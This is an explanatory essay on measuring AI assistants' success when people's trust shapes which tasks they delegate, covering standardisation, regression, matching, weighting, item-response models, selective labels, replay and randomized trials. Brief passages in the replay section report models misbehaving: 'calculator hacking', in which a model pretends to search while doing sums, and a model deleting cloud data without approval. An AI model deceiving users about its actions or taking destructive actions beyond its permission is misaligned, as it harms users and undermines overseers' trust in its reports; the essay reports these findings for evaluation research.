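Standardised rates can be imprecise when they give a lot of weight to a few tasks. A's 20 hard tasks determine half of its standardised rate. The margin of error on B's 7.5-point lead is about 13.5 points either way, so the lead could be due to chance. In Pinna and colleagues' data, Claude Code's 92.3% acceptance rate for documentation comes from about 13 requests, and one more rejection would have lowered it to about 85%. For changes to automated build and test systems, Claude Code had no requests, so there is no rate to standardise.

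A larger sample would not help if B's hard tasks were harder than A's. Suppose the label "hard" covers both moderately hard and very hard tasks, and the staff gave all the very hard ones to B:

| | Moderately hard | Very hard | All tasks labelled hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 10 of 20 (50%) | None | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Assistant B | 32 of 40 (80%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |

The totals are the same as before, so the standardised rates are still 70% and 77.5%. But on moderately hard tasks, the only hard ones that both assistants received, B leads by 30 points. If half the tasks were easy and half moderately hard, B's lead would be 17.5 points instead of 7.5.

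The remaining error can reverse the ranking. If 70 of B's 80 hard tasks were very hard, and B succeeded at 30% of those and 70% of the moderately hard ones, it would succeed at 35% of its hard tasks overall. Its standardised rate would be 65%, below A's 70%, although B is better at both easy and moderately hard tasks.

### Regression within task categories

A table becomes unwieldy when there are thousands of kinds of task. Regression can make the same kind of comparison with an equation:

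success = usual rate for the task category + advantage × (1 for a long-term user, 0 for a newer one) + random variation

The first term absorbs differences between categories, so the advantage measures how much better long-term users do within them.

In March 2026, Anthropic used this method to compare people who had joined Claude.ai at least six months earlier with newer users. It sorted conversations by the occupational tasks listed in O*NET, a US government database, and by narrower types of request, such as financial analysis of specific companies.

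| What the comparison holds fixed | Long-term users' lead in success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 5 points |
| Task and type of request | About 3 points |
| Task, type of request, model, purpose and country | About 4 points |

The fall from 5 points to 3 suggests that long-term users brought more of the kinds of tasks Claude usually succeeds at. Their prompts also took more schooling to understand, so prompts that look more demanding don't always have a lower success rate.

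The remaining lead reflects skill at using Claude only if the two groups' tasks were equally difficult within each category. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. One O*NET task can cover both small and large jobs, and users may bring harder versions of a task when the model improves. The regression understates long-term users' advantage in skill if they brought harder versions, and overstates it if they had learned which versions suit Claude.

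Survivorship could also produce a lead of this size. Suppose half of new users succeed 80% of the time and the other half 60%, for an average of 70%. If half of the less successful users leave within six months, the remaining users average 73.3%, even though nobody has improved.

Adding controls can make an estimate worse. If experience teaches people which model to choose, holding the model fixed removes part of the benefit of experience from the estimate. Anthropic's estimate rose slightly when it added controls for model, purpose and country together, so any such loss was small or the other controls outweighed it.

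### Matched comparisons

Matching compares only cases that share recorded characteristics. Anthropic used it in its study of Claude Code to see whether expertise helped, comparing sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of user (in a software occupation or not).

A session counted as a "verified success", the strictest outcome, if a model judged that the user had achieved their aim and there was firm evidence, such as a passing test or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. The gap was proportionally smaller for at least partial success, which novices reached in 77% of sessions and the others in 91% to 92%. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%.

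Matching on these characteristics makes it less likely that experts' higher success rate comes only from choosing different kinds of work. It does not account for anything missing from the transcripts, such as the state of the code before the session began.

The measures of expertise and verified success also overlap, because a model rated expertise partly by what users asked Claude to verify. Asking Claude to run the tests may therefore raise a user's expertise rating and also produce the evidence that counts as verified success. Two people could get equally good code, but only the one who asked for tests would have a verified success. Similarly, managers had the highest verified success rate of any large occupation in sessions that produced code, but Anthropic notes that this may be because they are more likely to say when they get what they asked for.

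### Weighting by the chance of receiving a task

Another method models how people assign tasks. It gives extra weight to tasks that a system rarely receives:

weight of a task = 1 ÷ probability that a task of this kind goes to this system

In the opening example, A received 80 of the 100 easy tasks and 20 of the 100 hard ones. Each of its easy tasks therefore has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, and each hard one a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. Its weighted rate is (72 × 1.25 + 10 × 5) ÷ 200 = 70%. B's easy tasks have a weight of 5 and its hard ones a weight of 1.25, so its weighted rate is (19 × 5 + 48 × 1.25) ÷ 200 = 77.5%.

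These match the standardised rates because the two assistants' combined work was half easy and half hard. Weighting is more useful when tasks differ in many ways at once, such as length, programming language and deadline. It may suit an analyst who knows more about how staff choose between assistants than about what makes tasks fail.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions for exact estimates from selectively recorded outcomes. Weighting needs both. The first, "missing at random", requires that tasks with the same recorded features not differ in ways that affect both which system receives them and how they turn out. Trust can easily break this condition, for instance if programmers give B the bugs they expect to be difficult.

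The second condition, "strict overlap", requires every kind of task to have a real chance of going to either system. If B received only one in every hundred easy tasks, each one it received would count 100 times, and a single failure could change the result. If B never received an easy task, it would have no results on easy tasks to weight.

### Estimating difficulty and ability together

The share of attempts that fail is a poor measure of a task's difficulty because, as *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) explains, it depends on how capable the systems that tried the task were. If a weak system fails half its attempts at one task and a strong system fails half its attempts at another, the second task is harder.

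Item-response models, which come from educational testing, estimate difficulty and ability together. The simplest is the Rasch model:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A system has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and about a 73% chance at a task one unit easier. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that best match the recorded successes and failures, and it doesn't require every system to attempt every task. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, fitted the model to incomplete results for 497 AI agents on 5,230 benchmark tasks. In about 94% of comparisons between a success and a failure, the model had assigned the success a higher probability.

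The method needs tasks that more than one system has tried, and ordinary usage records contain few of them. If A and B never attempted the same task, an analyst can't tell from the records whether B is a strong assistant given hard tasks or a mediocre one given easy tasks, because raising B's ability and the difficulty of all its tasks by the same amount leaves the predicted chances of success unchanged. Treating all tasks in a category as equally difficult would link the systems, but it would bring back the problem that one system may be given harder tasks within a category.

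The Rasch model also gives each system a single ability. Devin was better than Codex at tests and much worse at bug fixes, so one ability per system cannot describe both results.

Krsteski and Meyer point out that the estimates of difficulty and ability may reflect other factors. A task can appear difficult because it is impossible or because the grading is strict, and an agent can appear able because it has good tools. In usage records, vague instructions would make a task look harder. Close supervision would make the system look more able, so A could get credit for work that succeeded only because its users corrected its mistakes.

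### The weakness of difficulty ratings

Standardisation and related methods need someone to label tasks by difficulty, and small labelling errors can undo the correction. Suppose someone randomly mislabels 20% of the tasks in the opening example.

| | Labelled easy | Labelled hard | Half-and-half mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 88% | 70% | 79% |
| Assistant B | 78% | 62% | 70% |

A now appears better at both kinds of task and leads by 9 points after standardisation. Many of the tasks labelled hard in A's record are really easy, and many of those labelled easy in B's record are really hard. Mislabelling 7% of tasks would be enough to put A ahead.

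Language models now do much of this labelling, and their difficulty ratings can differ a lot from experts' ratings. *QuantumBench* (2025), a set of questions on quantum science, compared a GPT-5 model's ratings with those of human experts on a five-level scale. The experts put most questions at level 2 or 3. The model spread its ratings almost evenly over levels 2, 3 and 4, perhaps because detailed descriptions and equations made elementary questions look difficult. Newer models may match experts more closely.

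Ratings made after the work is done may also be skewed by the outcome, since a model that reads the whole transcript may call a task easy because the system solved it. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reviews earlier research showing that people are prone to hindsight bias, and one study found similar shifts when language models compared clinical timelines. It is unclear how strongly hindsight affects ratings of task difficulty, but even a moderate effect would matter.

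Suppose two assistants each receive 100 equally difficult tasks, and one solves 60 while the other solves 80. A rater labels 80% of the solved tasks easy and 80% of the failed tasks hard. If the results are reweighted so that easy and hard tasks each count for half, the assistants score about 56% and 72%, and the adjustment has reduced a real gap of 20 points to 16. If the rater labeled every solved task easy and every failed task hard, both assistants would score 100% on "easy" tasks and 0% on "hard" ones, and the gap would disappear.

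Anthropic's estimates of task value could have a similar problem, because a model made them from session transcripts. A large project that failed early may look like a small job. The matched comparison would then pair it with small jobs that succeeded.

Rating the prompt alone avoids hindsight, but the prompt may leave out what makes the task hard. "Fix the login bug" could take five minutes or a week. Krsteski and Meyer tested how well difficulty could be predicted before an agent started, using descriptions of the task, its environment and the available actions. Their best method's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.399 with the difficulty estimated from results, where 1 would be a perfect match. On unseen benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.225. Users' prompts usually contain less information than benchmark tasks, so ratings based on them may be even less accurate.

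A difficulty measure can also appear better than it is. Krsteski and Meyer gave every task the same difficulty and could still rank a success above a failure 71.5% of the time, because the agents differed in ability. Predicting success well therefore does not, by itself, show that a model's difficulty ratings are good.

Human completion time is the main alternative. According to *Agent psychometrics* (2026), Liu and colleagues found that difficulty estimated from AI results rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. This supports using time as a stand-in for difficulty, although Fithian found little increase in difficulty between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Usage records rarely contain real completion times, so a model usually has to estimate them too. To limit errors, *BRIDGE* (2026) gave models reference examples covering the expected range of difficulty and asked them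 to estimate the time from the task's description alone.

Appel and colleagues compared Anthropic's new ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations that users had submitted with feedback. They describe the ratings as "directionally accurate", meaning that a higher rating usually indicates more of the quality being rated. This is enough to detect broad trends, but the example of mislabelled tasks shows that it may not be enough to rank two systems with very different task mixes.

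### Controlling for supervision

People may check a trusted system less, so whether to compare systems only on tasks with equal supervision depends on the purpose of the comparison. A firm that plans to review all work in the same way should compare them under equal supervision. If its staff will keep checking the trusted system less, this comparison leaves out the effects of that difference.

Even for the first question, controlling for supervision can mislead, because people often step in when they see a task going wrong. Suppose two assistants, A and B, are equally good. Each receives 60 tasks that go smoothly and 40 that run into trouble, and succeeds on 95% of the first group and 40% of the second. Users step in on a random half of A's tasks, but trust B enough to step in only when there is trouble. Suppose also that stepping in does not change the result.

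| | Users stepped in | Users did not step in | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Assistant B | 40% | 95% | 73% |

On a mix in which users step in half the time, A scores 73% and B 67.5%, so the adjustment has created a 5.5-point gap between identical assistants. To avoid this, an analyst can control for things settled before the work began, such as a firm's rule that certain files always need a review. Controlling for the number of interruptions during a task or the length of the session is much riskier.

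### Tasks that nobody delegates

None of these methods can recover the result of a task that a system never received. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this difficulty in bail decisions. Researchers can find out whether a defendant returns to court only if a judge releases that defendant, and those kept in jail are unlikely to resemble those released.

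Lending has the same problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains it from experience with a microlending company. If a human approved a loan that the AI system would have refused, the repayment record showed whether the AI was right, but if a human refused a loan that the AI would have approved, there was no loan and so no record. Similarly, a firm can use its records to judge whether people should delegate less to an assistant, but the records are little help in judging whether they should delegate more.

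Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest a method called contraction, which uses the differences between decision-makers. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, since their outcomes are known. An algorithm then removes those it considers riskiest until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and researchers compare its failure rate with that judge's. In an office, the person who delegates almost everything to AI corresponds to the lenient judge, and her records include results for the kinds of tasks that her colleagues keep for themselves. But the comparison works only if she and her colleagues have similar work, and she may delegate so much because her work suits AI.

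In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here, even if the records contain everything that influenced the decision. If nobody delegates a certain kind of task, there are no results from it to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using experts' consistent decisions to fill in some of the missing results. For AI, this could mean assuming that a system would fail at any task that experienced users never delegate, but that assumption would be wrong wherever people underestimate the system.

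### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

When the records cannot give a single answer, they can still give a range. If some tasks were never delegated, the success rate over all tasks must lie between two bounds:

lowest possible rate = share delegated × success rate on delegated tasks

highest possible rate = lowest possible rate + share not delegated

Suppose a user delegates 60 of her 100 tasks and the system succeeds at 45 of them. Its success rate over all 100 tasks would be 45% if it would have failed at the 40 she kept, and 85% if it would have succeeded at all 40. The range is 40 points wide because she kept 40% of her tasks. D'Amour describes the same pattern in lending, where the width of the range depends on the share of applicants whom humans refused but the AI would have accepted.

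Such a wide range is often useless. A reasonable assumption can narrow it, though the result is only as believable as the assumption. For cases with the same recorded features, *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) limits how much the average outcome can differ between those with a recorded result and those without. The system succeeded at 75% of the tasks the user delegated. If its success rate on the tasks she kept would be no higher than that, and at most 50 points lower, its overall rate is between 55% and 75%.

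Sensitivity analysis shows how large a hidden difference would have to be to overturn a result. In the opening example, B leads by 7.5 points after standardisation. The lead would disappear if A could have succeeded at 65% of the hard tasks that B received, compared with the 50% it achieved on its own hard tasks. This would require B's hard tasks to be noticeably easier than A's. If the staff instead gave B harder tasks because they trusted it, B's true lead is probably larger. Lighter checking could also have inflated B's recorded success rate by leaving failures unnoticed.

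### A revised estimate of productivity growth

Anthropic's estimate of AI's effect on the US economy shows how much adjusting for success can matter. The company had estimated that widespread use of AI could raise annual labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points over a decade. The estimate weighted Claude's time savings on each task by the task's importance in the economy, but counted the savings in full whether or not Claude succeeded.

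Appel and colleagues corrected this by multiplying each task's time saving by its success rate:

adjusted saving = logarithm of (time without AI ÷ time with AI) × success rate

The estimate fell to 1.2 points using success rates from Claude.ai, which averaged 67%, and to 1.0 using those from the API, which averaged 49%. These figures come from November 2025.

The formula may overstate the time saved when AI sometimes fails. Suppose AI cuts a one-hour task to ten minutes, a sixfold speedup, and succeeds 67% of the time. The formula adjusts this to a 3.3-fold speedup. But if the user has to do the whole task by hand after each failure, the task takes about 30 minutes on average, which is only a twofold speedup. Appel and colleagues suggest that the formula could suit tasks made up of smaller parts, if people use AI only on the parts where it works.

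The adjustment also doesn't correct for the original selection, because the success rates come from tasks that users chose to bring. Suppose users bring half of all tasks of each kind, and Claude would succeed at only 30% of the others. Its average success rate across all tasks would then be 48.5% instead of 67%, and the estimate for Claude.ai would fall from 1.2 points to about 0.9, even if the time savings were the same.

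Missing tasks could also make the estimate too low, since Appel and colleagues assumed no gain on tasks that appeared fewer than 200 times in a million conversations. Including every task with at least 15 appearances would have raised the unadjusted estimate from 1.8 points to about 5. They chose the cut-off of 200 because it reproduced their earlier result, so the new figure of 1.8 does not independently confirm the earlier one.

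## Tests that fix the tasks or assign them at random

Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that somebody recorded. A controlled test avoids this problem because the researcher decides which system gets which task. But keeping trust from influencing the tasks also leaves out the work that people would bring only to a system they trusted. The main designs handle this trade-off differently:

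| Design | Same for both systems | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tasks | The tasks | Which system does better on those tasks | Whether people would send such tasks |
| Paired runs | Each user's request | Which result the user prefers | Requests meant only for a trusted system |
| Replay | Past requests | How a new system handles the old one's work | New kinds of work and new ways of asking |
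| Hidden random routing | The mix of people and, at first, their requests | The effect of changing the system | The effect of its reputation |
| Random access or encouragement | The mix of people | The effect of having or using a tool | Why their output changed |

### Fixed tasks

A benchmark gives every system the same tasks, and an uplift trial can likewise give every participant the same tasks. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked developers to write an HTTP server, a program that delivers web pages, as quickly as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster than those without it. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) describes a similar trial at Google. Google gave all participants the same coding task and told a random half to turn their AI features on and the rest to turn them off.

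When researchers set the task, participants can't hold back a job they would hate to do without AI, though they can still refuse to take part. But the result applies only to that task. An HTTP server is a small, self-contained program that a developer can write from scratch. When METR let experienced developers bring their own tasks from large projects in 2025, AI slowed them down. The tools and the people also differed, so the type of task may not explain the whole difference, but nobody could have predicted either result from the other.

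If a firm built its benchmark from tasks its staff already delegate, the benchmark would leave out tasks they don't yet trust the system to do. In the earlier example, the user delegates only tasks that the system has at least a 50% chance of completing. A benchmark built from the tasks delegated to the old system would show the success rate rising from 75% to 87.5% with the new one, but it wouldn't show that the new system can also do harder tasks.

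### Paired runs

In a public model arena, a visitor types a request, two models with hidden names respond, and the visitor votes for one. Because both models answer the same request, neither can get harder requests than its opponent. LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here* describes a version for programming, in which people compare two working apps on how well they function, how faithfully they follow the request, and design and taste.

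Hiding the models' names matters because a model's reputation affects how people rate it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 162 people, who were given an accurate, overly flattering or overly modest description of a language model. The descriptions changed people's first impressions, and using the model for three tasks reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

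Visitors to a public arena usually test models without using their own code and tools. Cognition's *Wave 14* (2026) introduced an arena in the company's code editor, Windsurf, where two unnamed agents work side by side on the user's real task. Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard* reports 40,000 votes in a week. Among the surprising results, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 beat OpenAI's GPT 5.2, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro.

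Speed explains much of this. Most arenas hold back the faster answer until both are ready, but Windsurf users could vote for the first agent to finish. Cognition found that for a large share of tasks, perhaps most, the first result was good enough or the slower one was not enough of an improvement. The votes therefore reflect both speed and quality. Cognition's own fast model also did well.

The difficulty of the requests affects how much the votes depend on ability. Suppose assistants A and B from the opening example answer the same requests, and one's success on a task tells nothing about the other's:

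| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Only A succeeds | 4.5% | 20% |
| Only B succeeds | 9.5% | 30% |
| Both succeed or both fail | 86% | 50% |

On easy tasks, 86% of votes would have to depend on something other than success, such as speed or style. An arena where people mostly bring small jobs could therefore rank a fast assistant above a more capable one. Users write their requests before they know which models will respond, so they cannot save the hardest ones for a model they trust. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means that users may never submit those requests to the arena.

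### Replay of past requests

A company can test a new model on requests that people sent to an old one. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI takes a sample of recent conversations, cuts each one off after a message from the user, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then counts how many replies contain various kinds of misbehaviour. After release, OpenAI repeats the count on real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

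In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested replay on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 it might have been 15 or 6.7. For kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test, which uses deliberately difficult prompts.

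The assumption that rates would stay the same was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, replay came closer than this assumption for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and was no more accurate on average. Where rates had changed substantially, it came closer in 8 of 11 cases. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

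Replay has a more basic weakness when trust changes what people delegate, because users chose the replayed tasks for the older model. Suppose B in the opening example is the successor to A:

| | Tasks people gave A | Tasks people gave B |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 82% | 58% |
| Assistant B | 88% | 67% |

Before release, the firm can run B only on A's tasks, so it would forecast a success rate of 88%. Once people give B harder work, the rate falls to 67%. The firm could then run A on B's tasks and find that A succeeds at only 58% of them. Running each system on the other's tasks would show that B is better on both sets and that the new tasks are harder.

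Williams and colleagues made part of this comparison by having GPT-5.4 continue conversations that people had begun with GPT-5.2, and others that people had begun with GPT-5.4 itself. The simulation was the same for both sets, so any difference came from the conversations. The largest difference for any kind of misbehaviour was a factor of about 2.5. The error for calculator hacking was much larger, at 21-fold, and came mostly from differences between the simulation and the live product.

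For this upgrade, changes in what people asked seem to have mattered less than flaws in the simulation. This is evidence against a very large effect of trust on safety records, at least in chat. But the two models were closely related, and OpenAI warns that past traffic may not match how people use a more capable model. The conversations also contained the old model's earlier replies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of users' choice of task.

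Forecasts were worse when Williams and colleagues used older conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with public chats from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT data. OpenAI cautions that replay cannot measure behaviour found in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages.

In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI also reports replaying its staff's past sessions with coding agents. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would be risky, so another model simulated the results of its commands, using a copy of the code from the time of the original session. A judge asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

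OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol continue the same sessions. Some of these sessions came from staff who were using an early version of Sol, so not all the tasks had been meant for GPT-5.5. Sol more often did things that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored real internal use, which suggests that a change in tasks was not the main cause. It cautions that the result is not a direct measure of safety outside the company. It also could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much.

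Replay also preserves the old instructions. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They asked 1,893 people to recreate a picture with an image generator, and randomly gave them OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3 without telling them which. People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target and wrote prompts 24% longer.

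When the researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, they got only 51% of the improvement. The rest came from people adapting their prompts to the better model, although that estimate is imprecise. The adapted prompts gave no clear benefit on DALL-E 2. A company that tested the new model only on old prompts would have missed about half of the improvement.

The longer prompts are evidence against the idea that better systems always get vaguer instructions. But participants did not know which model they had, so they were reacting to its pictures, not its reputation. Jahani and colleagues also propose a simple theory:

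quality = 1 − e^(−capability × skill × effort)

Users choose how much effort to put into a prompt by weighing the quality of the result against the work of writing it. The paper states that a better model encourages more effort, but the formula implies this only while users are getting less than about 63% of perfect quality. Above that level, a better model lets them put in less effort and still get a better result. Under this theory, prompts could therefore become longer while a model is mediocre and shorter once it is good.

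Finally, replay cannot restore tasks that never reached the system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that work rejected before it entered the queue stays missing, and recommends recording why each task was assigned as it was. With these records, a firm could at least tell whether staff had sent a task to a particular agent because they expected the task to be difficult.

### Random routing and announcements

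A company can also assign live users at random to one of two systems without telling them which one they have. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), GitHub tests new Copilot models by taking a small random sample of VS Code editor users and randomly assigning half to the current model and half to a candidate. In one experiment, people accepted fewer suggestions from the candidate, and its developers retrained it to fix the problem.

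If a company assigns each request to a system separately, users have no way to match their tasks to the system, but if it assigns each person to one system, they can learn what that system does well. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) reports an experiment that assigned each person, in which visitors to 100 shopping or company websites met one of two sales agents, or none, over 153 days. Returning visitors always got the same treatment.

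In a long experiment like this, the two groups may begin with similar requests and later send different ones. That difference would be an effect of the systems, because users were assigned to them at random. Adjusting for it would remove part of what the company needs to know. People's first requests give the best comparison of the systems on equal tasks, while later ones show what happens after users have gained experience with them.

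When a firm announces a new system, the system's reputation also affects the result. In the opening example, secretly replacing A with B would raise the success rate from 82% to 88%. If the firm announced the change and staff responded by sending B its harder mix of tasks, the rate would fall to 67%. If the firm randomly assigned staff to either the hidden change or the announced one, it could attribute the 21-point gap to the announcement. Staff assigned to the hidden change would need to stay unaware of it, which is difficult if the new system is noticeably faster or writes in a different style.

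### Staggered access and encouragement

A workplace trial can let people choose their own tasks and randomize who gets a tool, or who gets it first. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines three such trials of GitHub Copilot, covering 4,867 developers in total. Microsoft and Accenture offered Copilot to randomly chosen staff, and an unnamed manufacturer gave it to some teams up to six weeks before others.

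Many people ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. Comparing users with non-users would bring back the selection problem, since the keenest developers would have signed up first. The researchers instead compared everyone who had the offer with everyone who did not, and scaled up the difference to allow for low use:

effect on users = difference in output between the groups ÷ difference in the share using the tool

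If Copilot raised its users' output by 26%, a sign-up rate of 8.5% would produce a difference of only about 2% between the groups. After Microsoft sent reminders, the sign-up rate rose to 42.5%, which would produce a difference of about 11%.

Across the three trials, Cui and colleagues estimated that Copilot increased its users' completed pull requests by 26%, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The estimate applies to people who used Copilot because their employer offered it. Those who ignored the offer might have gained less, or nothing.

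The calculation assumes that offering people the tool changes their output only by getting them to use it. Accenture also offered training and asked managers to encourage adoption, which could have changed how people worked in other ways. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a trial among Alibaba's customer service staff, raises the similar concern that access might affect people even when they don't use the AI's suggestions.

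Because the developers did their normal jobs, the estimate includes any change in the work they took on, but a count of pull requests cannot show what that change was. Suppose a developer gets through 50% more work with AI but takes on jobs that are 25% larger. Her number of pull requests rises by only 20% (1.5 ÷ 1.25 = 1.2). The Copilot of 2022 and 2023 mainly completed code as people typed, so it left less room for such a change than today's agents do.

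These trials also become harder to run as a tool becomes popular. Microsoft ended its trial early because developers without Copilot were asking for it. By January 2024, 75.6% of the group with early access had used Copilot, compared with 64.0% of the others. A trial with a 12-point gap in use needs about 13 times as many people as one with a 42-point gap to reach the same precision. Employers could still stagger access to a new agent, but the trial would measure only what the agent adds to the AI tools people already have.

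### METR's options

After people's reluctance to work without AI undermined its second trial, METR listed several alternatives. One was a shorter, more intensive trial, possibly with higher pay, which would make it less of a burden for developers to submit tasks they might have to do without AI. But if the trial lasted only a few days, developers could postpone those tasks until it ended. It would also be too short to capture changes like the one in Cursor's study, where developers took four to six weeks to move to more complex work.

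Another option was to randomly assign developers instead of tasks, so that each person used AI for everything or for nothing. METR expects this to reduce the selection of tasks but worsen the selection of people, since those who rely on AI most would refuse to give it up entirely. The estimate would also be much less precise. If developers' average times per task had a standard deviation of half the mean, dividing METR's 57 developers into two groups would give a margin of error of about 26 percentage points either way, however many tasks each person did. Records of how fast each developer worked before the trial could narrow that margin.

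Fixing the tasks would prevent developers from withholding work, but it has the drawback already described. METR also plans to keep testing agents on their own, which measures the agents' ability but leaves out the people who decide what to delegate. Surveys can reach people who would never join a trial, but self-reports can be wrong. METR's first participants believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

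An observational study doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but the researcher has to estimate what would have happened without it. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) makes this estimate for Microsoft developers who were using Claude Code or Copilot's command-line agent in one week of January 2026. It compares the number of pull requests they completed over the next 16 weeks with a forecast based on the previous 15 months. The method accounts for changes that affected adopters and other developers alike. It cannot rule out that some people adopted an agent because they were starting a busy project, which would have raised their output anyway.

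Staggered access seems the most promising way to measure what a new tool adds to people's work, since people can keep using the tools they already rely on. Set tasks are better for comparing what two systems can do. None of METR's options would show whether trust causes people to send harder tasks, because none changes how much people trust a system without also changing the system.

### A direct test

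To test that claim, researchers would have to randomly assign people to hear different accounts of a system's reliability, let them choose their own tasks, and record how difficult the tasks are, how much the instructions leave out, and how carefully people check the results. No published study appears to have done all of this.

Morabito and colleagues gave everyone the same three tasks: recreating an image, writing a message to an employer and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of initials. They randomly combined three levels of actual model with three levels of described model, in both the GPT and Claude families, so some people used GPT-3.5 while believing it was GPT-5.

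On the phrases task, people whose model was worse than its description sent more messages, wrote shorter ones, and gave more orders. Their final answers were closer to the model's wording, with a similarity of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for people whose model was better than its description. These differences were small or inconsistent on the other tasks. The quality of the finished work depended on the real model. The description had no clear effect on quality, though a study of this size could have missed a modest one.

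People whose descriptions overstated their model may have sent short, repeated orders because the model kept failing, rather than because trust made their instructions vaguer. No description could overstate the strongest model or understate the weakest, so these people had weaker models on average. A fairer comparison would be between the 54 people who were told they had the best model and the 54 who were told they had the worst, since both groups used the same mix of real models.

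Other studies cover parts of the question. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) varied what people learned about AI systems' abilities and recorded how often they delegated, but it set the tasks in advance. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) gave people different descriptions of the same writing assistant to see how they handled its suggestions. The descriptions covered what the assistant did or how it worked, but not how often it was right. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), whether people checked a chatbot's answers depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as trust in chatbots, and less on the answers. The study did not assign trust at random, so people who trust chatbots may also differ in other ways.

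In a full test, researchers could first ask employees to list their upcoming tasks, before the employees hear anything about the assistant. Experts would rate the difficulty of each task and note the details that its instructions must include. The researchers would then randomly give each employee one of two descriptions of the assistant. Both descriptions could be true, so that nobody relied on a false claim in real work. For example, one could give the assistant's success rate on short tasks and the other its success rate on long tasks. Half of each group would use a stronger model and half a weaker one.

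People would then decide what to delegate, how to explain it and how closely to check it. The researchers would count the details missing from the explanations, and would plant a few harmless faults and count how many of them people caught. Experts who did not know which description or model a person had would grade the finished work, taking into account failures that the user missed.

Everyone should also delegate a few identical tasks, because choosing harder work could by itself change how much people write and check.

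If trust works as the theory suggests, the favourable description should lead people to send harder tasks, leave out more details and miss more of the planted faults. If both groups sent equally hard tasks, something else, such as price or real improvements in ability, would more likely explain why better systems receive harder work. The test also needs tasks that people are undecided about delegating. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, beliefs about the assistant had the least influence on questions about pictures, which people already delegated often.

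The test would not have to be very large. Suppose 40% of the tasks people send are hard under one description and 50% under the other. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a standard approximation gives:

tasks needed per group ≈ 16 × 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 400

The 0.45 is the average share of hard tasks, and the 0.10 is the difference to detect. Tasks from the same person tend to be alike, so they provide less information than tasks from different people. If each person sends ten tasks with a correlation of 0.2 between them, the number of tasks needed in each group rises by a factor of 2.8, to about 1,100 tasks from 110 people.
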